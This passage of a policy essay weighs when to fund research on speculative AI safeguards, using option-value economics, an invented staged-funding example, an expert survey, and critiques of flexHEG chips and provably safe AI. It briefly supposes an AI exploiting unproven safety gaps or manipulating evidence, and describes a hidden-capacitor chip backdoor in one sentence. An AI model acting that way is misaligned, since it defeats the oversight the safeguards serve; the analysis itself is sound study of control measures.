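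Lazar rejects unconditional forecasts. He is nearly as wary of reasoning about purely hypothetical systems, because nothing constrains the speculation and nobody can influence an imaginary machine. Better evidence will often make such work redundant before anyone has to act on it. He defends conditional study inside a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. His main example is the AI agent, a program that carries out complex tasks without direct supervision. He expects such agents to concentrate power further in an economy of large platform companies, but he treats this as a tendency that designers can still counter.

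He thinks looking ahead is most worthwhile when progress is fast, discoveries reach users quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over which one happens. In his view AI meets all four conditions, although he admits that the speed of adoption is contested and that slower adoption would leave more time to wait. Nanotechnology met the last condition less well, because ethicists could advise on whether the work should go ahead but could rarely change the design.

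These conditions separate the hardware proposals fairly well. A flexHEG would attach to a kind of chip that companies already sell, and a handful of firms and governments could require it, so it lies inside the horizon even though its enclosure is unproven. A tripwire for a quantum AI lies outside the horizon because its designer does not know what the monitor would have to connect to. Shelley-Egan and De Jong report no clear frontrunner between trapped ions and superconducting circuits as the basis for quantum computers.

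Lazar thinks that work on the ethics of even transformative AI is feasible and urgent now. He expects transformative AI to resemble today's systems at least as closely as R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, resembles the much older language model GPT-2. If he is wrong, he accepts that this work is neither feasible nor urgent for now.

### When the paradigm changes

A computer scientist who attended a 2018 workshop on AI safety came away doubting what many researchers hoped, that safety methods for the systems of the day would carry over to far more powerful ones. City transport shows how such a hope can fail. In the 1890s more than 100,000 horses worked in New York, and their manure and carcasses threatened public health. An engineer could reasonably have spent a career on removing the waste. Electric trams and cars then made the problem disappear, but cars brought new dangers, such as exhaust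 fumes, that nobody in the age of horses could have solved.

A change in the basic way engineers build and use a technology can make earlier safety work useless even when the original danger remains. Horses and cars both run people over, but precautions against bolting horses have little in common with traffic lights and airbags. The same writer listed features of machine learning that might not last: separate phases of training and use, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), learning by small adjustments to a model's parameters, and agents that choose from a fixed menu of actions. The writer believed most of these would probably be obsolete within decades.

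The development of large language models supports part of this argument. Some earlier safety research tested agents in small simulated grids, where the designer had specified every possible action. Today's models learn first from huge amounts of text and can act through ordinary software. A safeguard that depends on a fixed list of actions is hard to apply to such a system.

The more general ideas survived. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews current methods and finds that researchers still train models on human preferences and still struggle with rewards that fail to capture what people want and systems that learn the wrong goal. Reinforcement learning now helps teach language models to reason. Reward specification was singled out in the 2018 argument as a problem that would matter only if much of the old paradigm lasted, and enough of it has. But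 the prediction allowed for decades, and only eight years have passed, so more of the ideas on the list may still become obsolete.

Work lost more when it was closely tied to the details of one kind of system. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and that warning applies as well to language models as to the machines he knew. Safety hardware is especially vulnerable to this kind of loss. Language models changed AI without replacing the digital computer, so methods developed for the old systems could be carried over to the new ones as software. Much less could be carried over from an enclosure shaped for one kind of chip, or from a monitor that reads one kind of quantum state.

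### What premature work costs

Advocates of waiting say that starting too soon has several drawbacks. Some arise on a small scale even when the research is done only on paper, while others arise only when a government or company begins to rely on the mechanism.

The most common complaint is that speculative work draws researchers and money away from present problems. Nordmann and Rip made it in reply to the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. That comparison leaves out what the people raising the concern could have worked on instead. By 2009 nanoethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Yet Nordmann and Rip found that its scholars were preoccupied with implants that might one day read thoughts and had mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already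 helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could alter moods and even personalities.

Lazar answers that the amount of attention is not fixed. Concern about a future harm may draw people towards a related present one, and only evidence can show whether it does. This is a good reply about public attention, and Nordmann and Rip do not show that ethicists would have turned to deep-brain stimulation if nobody had mentioned mind-reading. It is weaker for engineers with rare skills, since a specialist in quantum hardware who spends a year on a tripwire cannot spend that year on anything else. That loss is small for a paper study but large for a prototype, even if no policy ever depends on the result.

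A mechanism can give false reassurance only if somebody relies on it. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to AI alignment that may never come could delay measures that people already need. Waiting for a promised device such as the flexHEG could delay them too. Even a working device may protect people less than they assume. Großmann notes that well-behaved AI systems can do harm in combination, and that rare failures add up at scale. A safeguard that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

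The best reply is that an unexamined idea can be reassuring too. Policy papers may cite it hopefully for years when a few weeks of study could have ruled it out, as happened when Sevilla and Moreno looked into detecting collapsed quantum states. People can also rely on a future solution without relaxing in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns on extinction risk, wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. A paper study that states its conditions is therefore more likely to reduce false reassurance than to create it. The danger is that a later reader will apply Nordmann's foreshortening to the defence instead of the threat, dropping the conditions so that "if this safeguard works, we can relax" becomes "we can relax".

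Committing early to the wrong design can do longer-lasting damage, because standards and factories can stay in use after the assumptions behind them prove wrong. A monitoring standard written for superconducting machines might work poorly for trapped-ion machines, and manufacturers who had invested in it would resist changing it. Collingridge's remedy of keeping designs easy to correct does not work for every harm. De Jong points out that a large quantum computer's core abilities would threaten existing encryption, however adaptable its design. The best argument against waiting comes from the other side of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that technologies become hard to change once they are established. Leaving out a safeguard is also a design decision, and may be as hard to reverse as adopting the wrong one.

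A paper study commits nobody to a design, whereas standards, production lines and treaties create commitments that are hard to reverse. A study may still have some influence on later designs. De Jong cites research suggesting that the first descriptions of a future technology continue to shape the debate about it. Authors can limit this effect by working through more than one possible machine.

Researchers can also lose credibility when their predictions fail, and others in the field may suffer for it. Nordmann and Rip feared that worries about the most futuristic kinds of nanotechnology would reflect badly on all the work then under way. Yet researchers are strongly tempted to overstate. Shelley-Egan and De Jong recall a widely recognised problem in nanotechnology, where researchers competing for funds had to claim more than was reasonable to achieve reasonable results, and could then only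 hope that the disappointment would be mild.

Lazar reasonably replies that a warning can look mistaken because it worked. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems could discriminate against minorities, developers corrected some of the worst cases, and the harm so far has been smaller than the early literature suggested it might be. This defence is fair when someone can point to the corrections, but it doesn't help the designer of a safeguard for a machine that was never built, because that safeguard prevented nothing. That designer's best protection is to have made only conditional claims, which can still be true if the machine never arrives. A paper study written that way risks little beyond its authors' time. But if a government has used the same idea to justify a treaty or a large budget, the idea's failure may also make people slower to believe the next warning, even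 one about hardware that already exists.

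## The case for small, staged studies

A government that doubts whether a safeguard will work can pay for a small first study and use the result to decide whether to pay for more. Economists have analysed such decisions since the 1970s, mostly about land, factories and fuel. Their work helps show when a small study is better than a full programme or a delay.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

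Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced a version of it for decisions about land. A planner who leaves a valley alone this year can still develop it next year, but cannot undo the development afterward. If better information about the damage is coming, a planner who ignores this will be too ready to develop.

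*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to companies. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives a small example. A project costs $3 today and will pay $3.20, for a profit of 20 cents. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with even odds. A company that waits will invest only if the cost falls, so it makes $1.20 half the time, or 60 cents on average. It does better by waiting, even though investing today is profitable.

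Let X be the profit from investing next year, which will be either $1.20 or −$0.80. A company that must commit itself before it learns the cost can expect 20 cents, and one that can look first can expect 60. The difference of 40 cents is the option value:

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

Here E is the average over the possible outcomes. The option value is never negative, because a company that looks first can always turn down a bad outcome.

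Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the land and company versions of option value are equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, argues that the land version measures what the information is worth to someone who waits, whereas the company version measures the net value of waiting. The distinction matters for safeguards because a funder who delays research keeps the money but may lose the chance to have the mechanism in time. The OECD adds that option value exists only if there is an opportunity to learn more.

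### Facts that time reveals and facts that only research reveals

Pindyck gives another example, in which waiting is useless because the company can learn what the project will cost only by starting it. The first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that this will finish the project, and otherwise a second phase will cost $4. The finished project pays $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so the project seems to lose 20 cents. But the company can stop if the first phase doesn't finish the project. With that option, it spends $1 and collects $2.80 half the time, for an average gain of 40 cents.

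Pindyck calls this technical uncertainty, and it can justify starting a project that looks like a loss. Prices and regulations, by contrast, change whether or not the company invests, and uncertainty about prices can be a reason to delay a project even when it looks profitable.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made a similar distinction about land development. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a region's plants without developing the land, and Fisher and Hanemann thought this situation was more common. Like the biologists' work, a feasibility study of a safeguard can produce information without committing anyone to build it.

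Most speculative mechanisms involve both kinds of uncertainty. Hardware companies will eventually show whether trapped ions or superconducting circuits make the better quantum computer, so safety researchers don't need to study that question themselves. But nobody will learn whether a flexHEG's enclosure can withstand a hostile state's engineers until someone builds one and attacks it. The designer of a quantum tripwire therefore gains more by waiting than the designer of a flexHEG does.

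Economists have also applied this reasoning to public research. After the oil embargo of 1973, American officials debated a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal. In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin thought the government should instead have asked whether the fuel was promising enough to justify further study. Estimates of its cost ran from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their main case, a $10 billion development programme could lead to an industry producing a million barrels a day. They calculated that the next stage was worth funding even if officials expected the fuel to cost as much as $11 a barrel more than imported oil, whereas an all-or-nothing decision would have rejected the fuel if it was expected to cost any more than imported oil.

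Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as continuous review. A funder would therefore not need an elaborate system of checkpoints. But staging has no advantage if the government learns nothing from the stages or cannot withdraw its money.

### An invented example

Suppose a funder is considering a safeguard that would take five years and $100 million to develop (all figures in this example are invented). The danger has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, and the safeguard is useless unless it is ready first. The safeguard has a 20 per cent chance of being feasible and, if it is ready in time, a 25 per cent chance of being adopted. B is the benefit if it is both ready in time and adopted.

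If work starts now, the chance of finishing in time is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Multiplying this by 0.2 and 0.25 gives a 0.0295 chance of obtaining B. The expected net return for a funder who commits the whole sum now is 0.0295B minus $100 million.

The funder could instead wait three years, on the assumption that other people's work will by then have shown, at no cost to the funder, whether the safeguard is feasible. Waiting lowers the chance of finishing in time to 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and the chance of obtaining B to 0.0215. But the funder spends the $100 million only if the safeguard is feasible and the danger has not yet arrived, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.73 × $100 million, or $14.6 million.

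Or the funder could begin now with a one-year, $5 million study to determine whether the safeguard is feasible, and spend the other $95 million only if it is and there is still time. The expected cost is $5 million + 0.2 × 0.9 × $95 million, or $22.1 million, and the chance of obtaining B is the same as under full commitment.

| Plan | Value | If B is $0.8 billion | If B is $2 billion | If B is $12 billion |
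|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit everything now | 0.0295B − $100 million | −$76 million | −$41 million | $254 million |
| Wait three years | 0.0215B − $14.6 million | $3 million | $28 million | $244 million |
| Study first, then decide | 0.0295B − $22.1 million | $2 million | $37 million | $332 million |

If B is below about $0.68 billion, none of the plans is worthwhile. Between $0.68 billion and $0.94 billion, waiting is best. Above that, the staged study is best, and it beats full commitment by $77.9 million whatever the value of B. Full commitment beats waiting only if B exceeds about $10.7 billion. So if B is between $0.94 billion and $10.7 billion, a funder who considers only full commitment and waiting will choose to wait, even though the staged study is better.

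Information can also be valuable without making delay worthwhile. If B is $12 billion, a funder who waits saves about $58 million by learning for free whether the safeguard is feasible. But waiting is still worth $10 million less than committing everything now, because the delay makes the safeguard more likely to come too late. Fisher and Hanemann accused another economist of confusing the value of information with the net benefit of waiting.

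### What can break the result

The example assumes that $5 million can settle the question. If the study is uninformative and the funder goes ahead regardless, the funder saves money only by stopping if the danger arrives in the first year. The expected cost rises to $90.5 million, and starting now is better than waiting only if B exceeds about $9.5 billion. If the study identifies half of the infeasible designs, the threshold is about $5.2 billion.

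A study can also do harm by wrongly rejecting good ideas. If it rejects one feasible design in five, B must exceed about $2 billion for the study to be better than waiting. If it rejects more than about 27 per cent of them, waiting is better at every value of B that would make the project worthwhile. Sevilla and Moreno rejected one way to monitor a quantum AI because of physics that better engineering will not change. A paper study that rejects a device because today's parts are too slow or too expensive is much less reliable.

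Assuming that the funder will learn whether the safeguard is feasible without paying for a study favours waiting. If nobody else is working on the safeguard, the funder will know no more in three years than now. The same staged study will still be available, but there is a 27 per cent chance that the danger will have arrived in the meantime. Delay then reduces the value of the study by 27 per cent, so if the study is worth doing at all, it is worth doing now. In the example, the study is worth doing once B exceeds about $0.75 billion.

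Adoption can matter as much as feasibility. If the chance of adoption is 0.05 instead of 0.25, every threshold rises fivefold. With B at $2 billion, the staged study goes from a gain of $37 million to a loss of about $10 million, and waiting loses money too. This is a reason to ask likely users about a device before testing its parts. If the $5 million study could also determine whether anyone would adopt the safeguard, its expected cost would drop to $9.3 million and it would pay for itself once B passed about $0.31 billion. No study could determine that completely, because adoption depends partly on future politics, but interviews with chip companies and treaty negotiators would cost little.

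A staged programme also needs a funder who can stop it. If the funder spends the other $95 million whatever the study finds, the plan is no better than full commitment. Suppose that one time in ten the project continues after the study finds that it cannot work, perhaps because it has employees and political supporters by then. The expected cost rises by $6.8 million, and B must exceed about $1.8 billion, nearly twice the original threshold, for the study to beat waiting. Funders can also abandon too many projects. Pindyck mentions work by the economist Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, who found that this happens when investors know less than the managers about what the work will cost.

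The case for staging is weaker if the study delays the main work. A one-year delay would lower the chance of being in time from 0.59 to 0.53, and committing everything at once would then be the best plan if B exceeded about $26 billion. A crash programme can therefore make sense when the stakes are very high and a study would cause a delay that can't be made up later. Funders can often avoid the delay by running the study alongside the first year of ordinary research, as the example assumes.

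### When to stop

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general rule for when to pay for the next stage. Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project and μ the benefit now expected from finishing it. Let σ be the standard deviation of that benefit, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be wrong. The funder should continue as long as

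C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of those draws that are at least as large as μ. If there is no uncertainty, this becomes the ordinary rule to continue if the benefit exceeds the cost. More uncertainty makes the funder more willing to go on. Once σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the next stage is worth buying even if the expected benefit is zero. With $100 million left to spend, that means a standard deviation of about $125 million.

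The rule assumes that the funder reviews the project continuously, that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, and that the possible benefits follow a bell curve. The benefits of a speculative safeguard do not follow a bell curve, because the most likely outcome is no benefit and there is a small chance of a very large one. A funder can reasonably conclude from the rule that uncertainty favours another stage if that stage will reduce it, but should not put a safeguard's numbers into the formula.

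The order of the stages affects the expected cost of testing, though neither Roberts and Weitzman nor the synfuels study chooses that order. Suppose a device must pass two tests that cost $1 million and $10 million, and it has an even chance of failing each. If the cheap test comes first, the expected cost is $6 million. If the expensive test comes first, it is $10.5 million. The part engineers know how to build is usually the least likely to end the project, though they may prefer to begin with it. The funder should also write down which result would end the project before anyone's job depends on the answer.

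### Very large benefits and very small probabilities

All these calculations depend on B, and for a safeguard against catastrophe, B can be set arbitrarily high. If B is $10 trillion, committing $100 million now would be worthwhile even if the safeguard had only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being feasible. An advocate could justify almost any project this way. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting a large enough benefit outweigh any improbability.

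Staging does not remove the problem, because no plausible test result would end the project for a funder who only checks whether the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose the first-year study lowers the chance that the safeguard is feasible from 1 in 5 to 1 in 1,000. Most people would stop there, but this funder would continue because, with B at $10 trillion, the remaining $95 million still buys an expected benefit of about $1.6 billion.

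The most useful reply is that the money has other uses. After that discouraging study, the safeguard has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being feasible, ready in time and adopted. If another project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the same catastrophe for the same money, it is about six times as good, whatever B is. Cotton-Barratt's model also compares two uses of effort, and leaves out the size of the harm for this reason. The funder should therefore stop when the next $95 million would do more good elsewhere, which may be long before the expected benefit falls below $95 million. This reply is weaker when the other project addresses a much smaller harm, because B no longer cancels.

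Nobody can estimate such small chances well for a machine that does not exist, and the errors do not cancel out. A funder who picks the proposal with the highest estimate out of hundreds will tend to pick one whose chances somebody has overestimated, and a huge B makes the error larger. This is a reason to trust an estimate less when it rests on a long chain of guesses, but it does not show that the true chance is zero.

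A large B can also count against a project. If announcing a safeguard made governments relax, and so raised the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 15,000, that would cancel a 1 in 15,000 chance of preventing it. An advocate who multiplies the small chance of success by $10 trillion must do the same with the small chance of harm.

Some people would ignore any chance below a certain level. That rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out the combined chance of success across many projects. Suppose a funder ignores every chance below 1 in 500 and is considering 1,000 independent projects, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster. The funder would reject them all, although there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

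These replies limit the objection but do not refute it. Someone who believes that only one project could prevent an enormous loss, and that it has a small but real chance of success, can still consistently argue for continuing it. The case for studying the invented safeguard does not depend on that argument. The safeguard has about a 3 per cent chance of success, and the staged study is the best plan once B passes $0.94 billion, which is less than the losses from many ordinary disasters.

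### Asking experts to choose among the bets

Comparing a safeguard with other uses of the money requires some idea of how good those uses are, and one way to get it is to ask researchers. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied, roughly half of whom worked in universities.

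Respondents rated only areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two averages to score its promise. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

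Forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow came first, with 21.25 out of a possible 25. Most of the other leading areas involved testing or monitoring AI systems. Work on hardware and infrastructure ranked lower:

| Area | Rank out of 76 | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, which isolates models and data inside secure hardware | 23 | 15.67 |
| Continuous monitoring and threat detection | 33 | 14.33 |
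| Data centre security | 34 | 14.20 |
| Supply chain integrity | 41 | 13.71 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 48 | 12.76 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 49 | 12.50 |
| Special chips for computing on encrypted data | 61 | 10.71 |

Tamper-proofing and built-in monitoring, the two areas closest to flexHEGs, came 48th and 49th. The list hardly covers hardware that nobody has built. It has no entry for quantum computing, and the safety of whole-brain emulation (a computer copy of a human brain) received too few ratings to rank.

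The ranking is fragile because only six or seven people rated each hardware area. If one of the seven who rated tamper-proofing had given it the highest score instead of the lowest on both scales, that area would have risen from 48th to 15th. The experts may also have favoured their own fields, and O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as one piece of evidence among many. The survey is also nearly two years old, which is a long time in AI.

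The question about $10 million over two years suits a funder who is choosing a first study, but it disadvantages slow or expensive work. Respondents gave confidential computing and supply chain integrity 4.57 for importance, higher than five of the top ten areas, but scored them lower on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for such work. If they are right, some hardware problems can't be divided into small studies that are each informative, and the case for staging them is weaker than the invented example suggests.

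The experts also disagreed about hardware more than about most subjects. Four of the ten areas with the widest spread of ratings were on hardware and infrastructure, including the two closest to flexHEGs. A funder who looked only at average scores would put these areas aside, even though a cheap test of something informed people disagree about may change more minds than another study of a subject on which they already agree. This holds only if they disagree about something a test can settle, such as whether an enclosure survives an attack, rather than whether governments would ever require the device.

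## How authors justify proposals they call speculative

A funder choosing among such projects learns about most of them from documents that their advocates wrote. The advocates usually expect doubt and tend to answer it in one of six ways. Each answer is a valid reason to do something, but several justify only a line in a research agenda or a few weeks of study, while the advocates who give them want prototypes or new regulations.

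### Admitting the uncertainty

The simplest defence is to say openly that a proposal is speculative. In their report on flexHEGs, the proposed tamper-proof units for AI chips, Petrie and colleagues describe the international risks that the units would address as "various degrees of speculative". They call their accounts of how the units would check or enforce particular rules "rough sketches", and are not sure that all of these would be feasible or even desirable. The reasoning is that readers can discount a claim for themselves if they know it is uncertain.

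Calling a proposal speculative is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it gives nobody a reason to do the work. Petrie and colleagues apply the label to the risks and uses of their device, but they are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". That claim is hard to dispute, because they let early versions compromise on security. If a server in a locked room with a camera counts as a variant, the claim is already true, but it is no evidence that an enclosure could withstand a hostile state. In the conclusion, they acknowledge significant technical challenges but write that the potential benefits "justify the required investment", without estimating how likely those benefits are.

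An appendix to the same report does much better because it gives specific reasons for doubt. In researcher David Dalrymple's original idea, the chip would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues think early versions probably cannot do this. A chip cannot observe whether its user has malicious intentions, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test them. Nobody could reasonably trust such a device before it had been in wide use, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of owners and locations. Because a reader can examine each of these reasons and see what would have to change, they support further study on paper, whereas a bare label would support little more than a mention in an agenda.

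### Conceding that the sceptics may be right

Petrie and colleagues consider two objections to flexHEGs. One is that the device is excessive for the problems AI poses today, and the other is that the danger is so urgent that the device would come too late. They concede, "One of these skeptical perspectives may indeed prove to be correct." They still want research funded because they think flexHEGs, or something like them, are likely enough to prove valuable in some way.

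A funder can accept this reasoning without believing that the project will probably succeed, but could easily misjudge how unlikely success is. The two doubters disagree about how close the danger is, yet both of their objections lower the chance that the device will be useful. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the danger never becomes serious enough for states to want the device, and a 35 per cent chance that it arrives before the device is ready. That leaves at most a 25 per cent chance that the device will be useful, and engineers still have to make it work. Those odds may be good enough to justify funding, but Petrie and colleagues give no figure of their own, so nobody can tell from their argument how much money the project deserves.

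Admitting that the whole idea may be mistaken is consistent with researching it in stages, up to and including a prototype. It fits badly with making anyone use the device, yet the report also suggests that policymakers create demand by writing location checks and tamper responses into export rules, and tamper protection into security standards for data centres. Given that admission, those measures need to be justified on other grounds, and they may be sensible for reasons such as keeping chips from being moved or seized. The report is more careful about relying on flexHEGs. It points out that governments could set up many other methods sooner, such as inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, and it would keep these available in case flexHEGs come late.

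### Usefulness elsewhere

Petrie and colleagues list five ways in which the research could pay off even if the full device fails or comes late. For instance, they call better hardware and software security "obviously valuable in innumerable ways". A funder should ask how much of each benefit would come without the project, and their report contains much of the answer. Demand for security had already led chip makers to offer confidential computing. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would extend this to work spread over several chips, and Amazon was developing network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. The answers in the table are rough judgements based on that commercial demand.

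| Side benefit | Would it come anyway? |
|---|---|
| Better security for chips, software and the weights of AI models | Largely, because customers already pay for it |
| Less secure versions that help domestic regulators check companies without learning their secrets | Partly, because companies are already developing ways to prove that nobody has tampered with a model |
| A few prototypes for trial runs, such as tests of an AI model whose results rival states could trust | Probably not, because few commercial customers need them |
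| Some extra confidence about other states' behaviour, even from a device they do not fully trust | Probably not, but this is a weaker form of the main benefit |
| Better verification in a world that AI has already transformed | Unclear, and this is the main benefit arriving late |

Only the trial runs are both separate from the project's main purpose and unlikely to happen without it. For general security, the project should get credit only for improvements that would not have happened anyway. If Nvidia would have shipped a feature in two years and the research gets it shipped six months sooner, the benefit is six months of better security. A funder who mainly wants secure chips could also pay for them directly, and would probably get more of them. This justification is strongest for prototypes of components with several uses, such as an open-source security processor, and weakest for components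 that only a treaty would require.

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, use the same defence in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that work on provable safety is not premature, even though nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans", because proofs about simpler things such as cybersecurity would already bring "huge wins". They are right about the wins, since programmers have already built an operating-system kernel, seL4, with formal proofs of its properties, and it needed no new kind of hardware. But this is a reason to work on cybersecurity now, and it leaves open whether it is premature to work on proving that a system won't harm humans.

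### Consistency with known physics

In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would make products by moving reactive molecules into place one after another. Zyvex, a company founded to develop the technology, summarized his conclusion as there being "no known physical reason" why people could not master it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the idea, says the proposed machines would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and perform more than a million assembly operations a second.

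Drexler called his method "exploratory engineering" or "theoretical applied science". As Chris Phoenix explained it for Nanotechnology Now in 2004, the designer applies the best available science to a practical problem and works out a plan that ought to succeed. Because nobody can build the machine to check, the designer chooses simple, well-understood parts and leaves wide margins for error. If the calculations are right, machines at least as capable as the design are possible, and later engineers may find better ones. The plan is not a forecast or a set of manufacturing instructions, but if it is careful, it may persuade cautious engineers to try.

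In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle defend studying machines that cannot yet be built. They argue that engineers who cannot think systematically about such machines will probably take longer to build them. The book compares the task to climbing a mountain from a series of camps, whose positions depend on the route to the top. Similarly, a designer who knows the final machine can work backwards to the tools it requires, instead of working forwards and trying approaches that lead nowhere. Freitas and Merkle also caution that being able to see the goal does not mean it is close.

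Showing that a machine would obey the laws of physics does not show that anyone can build it, because the tools to make it, or the tools to make those tools, may not exist. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, finds no obvious errors in Drexler's book and agrees that the proposals "do not obviously break physical laws". He still sees difficulties, and thinks that anyone comparing approaches to nanotechnology has to consider how easy each would be to carry out as well as what it could finally do. Only the last two of the book's sixteen chapters, as listed in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, deal with getting from existing technology to the machines.

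Each step also needs funding. Nick Szabo's essay *Theoretical Applied Science* discusses the "product desert" between present tools and nanotechnology, a long stretch of development that yields little to sell. Szabo recommends writing speculative business plans alongside the speculative designs, and has written one for mining gold on Mars, based on the assumption that the planet has ores as rich as those of prehistoric Earth.

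Wide margins protect a design against the errors its designer thought of, such as more heat or vibration than expected, but not against a chemical reaction that nobody considered. The strength of "no known reason" as an argument also depends on how hard people have looked for one. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, complained that people had argued about the consequences of nanotechnology as if it were inevitable, and that nobody had published a critique of its feasibility.

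Exploratory engineering is better suited to studying dangers than to studying safeguards. To show that a dangerous machine is possible, a designer needs only one design that works. A safeguard has to withstand every attack an intelligent opponent might choose, and the opponent will look for cases that the design's margins don't cover. Physics can also rule a mechanism out more decisively than it can support one. Showing that physics permits a mechanism is enough to put it on a research agenda or begin a paper study, but anyone requesting money for a prototype also needs to explain how to build it.

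### Nothing weaker will do

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that their plan is complex and has many components, "some of which don't yet exist". They argue that humanity should undertake it anyway because nothing else will work. Their argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have only finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may exploit it. They conclude that people need systems that come with proofs of safety, and need to see those proofs, because an AI could manipulate any weaker kind of evidence.

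Relying on proofs is attractive because they are hard to find but easy to check. A program of about 300 lines can check proofs in one widely used system, so people could let an AI they do not trust search for a proof and then verify it with little computation. To control physical machines this way, Tegmark and Omohundro call for "provably compliant hardware", which would check a formal specification before acting. Such a chip would run only programs with a proof of compliance, and a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences with a proof of safety.

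Much of that hardware does not exist yet, as their list of research problems shows. Engineers would need a mathematical framework for physical devices comparable to the one for software, sensors whose readings they could prove valid, and tamper detectors proven to catch every physically possible attack. They would also need chips that inspectors could check for hidden flaws. In one known attack, a rare instruction slowly charges a tiny capacitor hidden in the chip until the capacitor opens a back door.

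The argument from Gödel's theorem is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns what follows from a set of axioms, here a description of the machine and its surroundings. If a safety property can't be proved, it fails in some situation that fits the description, but if the description is incomplete, that situation may never arise in the actual machine. A proof also covers only machines that match the description, and even when one exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

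In the abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path that *guarantees* control of AGI. Later in the paper, they also call it probably the only way to avoid existential risk, which is a much larger claim, since people often survive dangers without a guarantee. The difference affects how much spending seems reasonable. They ask whether human survival might be worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, in a world economy of about $105 trillion. Even if they are right that nothing weaker would work, that is not evidence that anyone can build the device they need.

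### The critics of formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against relying on it in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, so they could rule out certain failures caused by bugs, but they could not prove that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

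Dickson thinks the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years, whereas in 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Collecting the data to start such a simulation would be as hard as running it. Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson also expects any guarantee to need intensive and continuous inspections, because a buyer who receives a machine and a proof cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that machine.

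Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, raised similar doubts in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. His targets included *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes checking an AI's outputs against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds says this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He thinks provably safe DNA synthesis would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He still wants safety research to include formal verification, and objects mainly to overclaiming.

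Omohundro replied in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that nobody has to verify existing systems because engineers can design new ones that can be verified. He also said that known physical laws fully describe everyday phenomena and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in them. He cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate.

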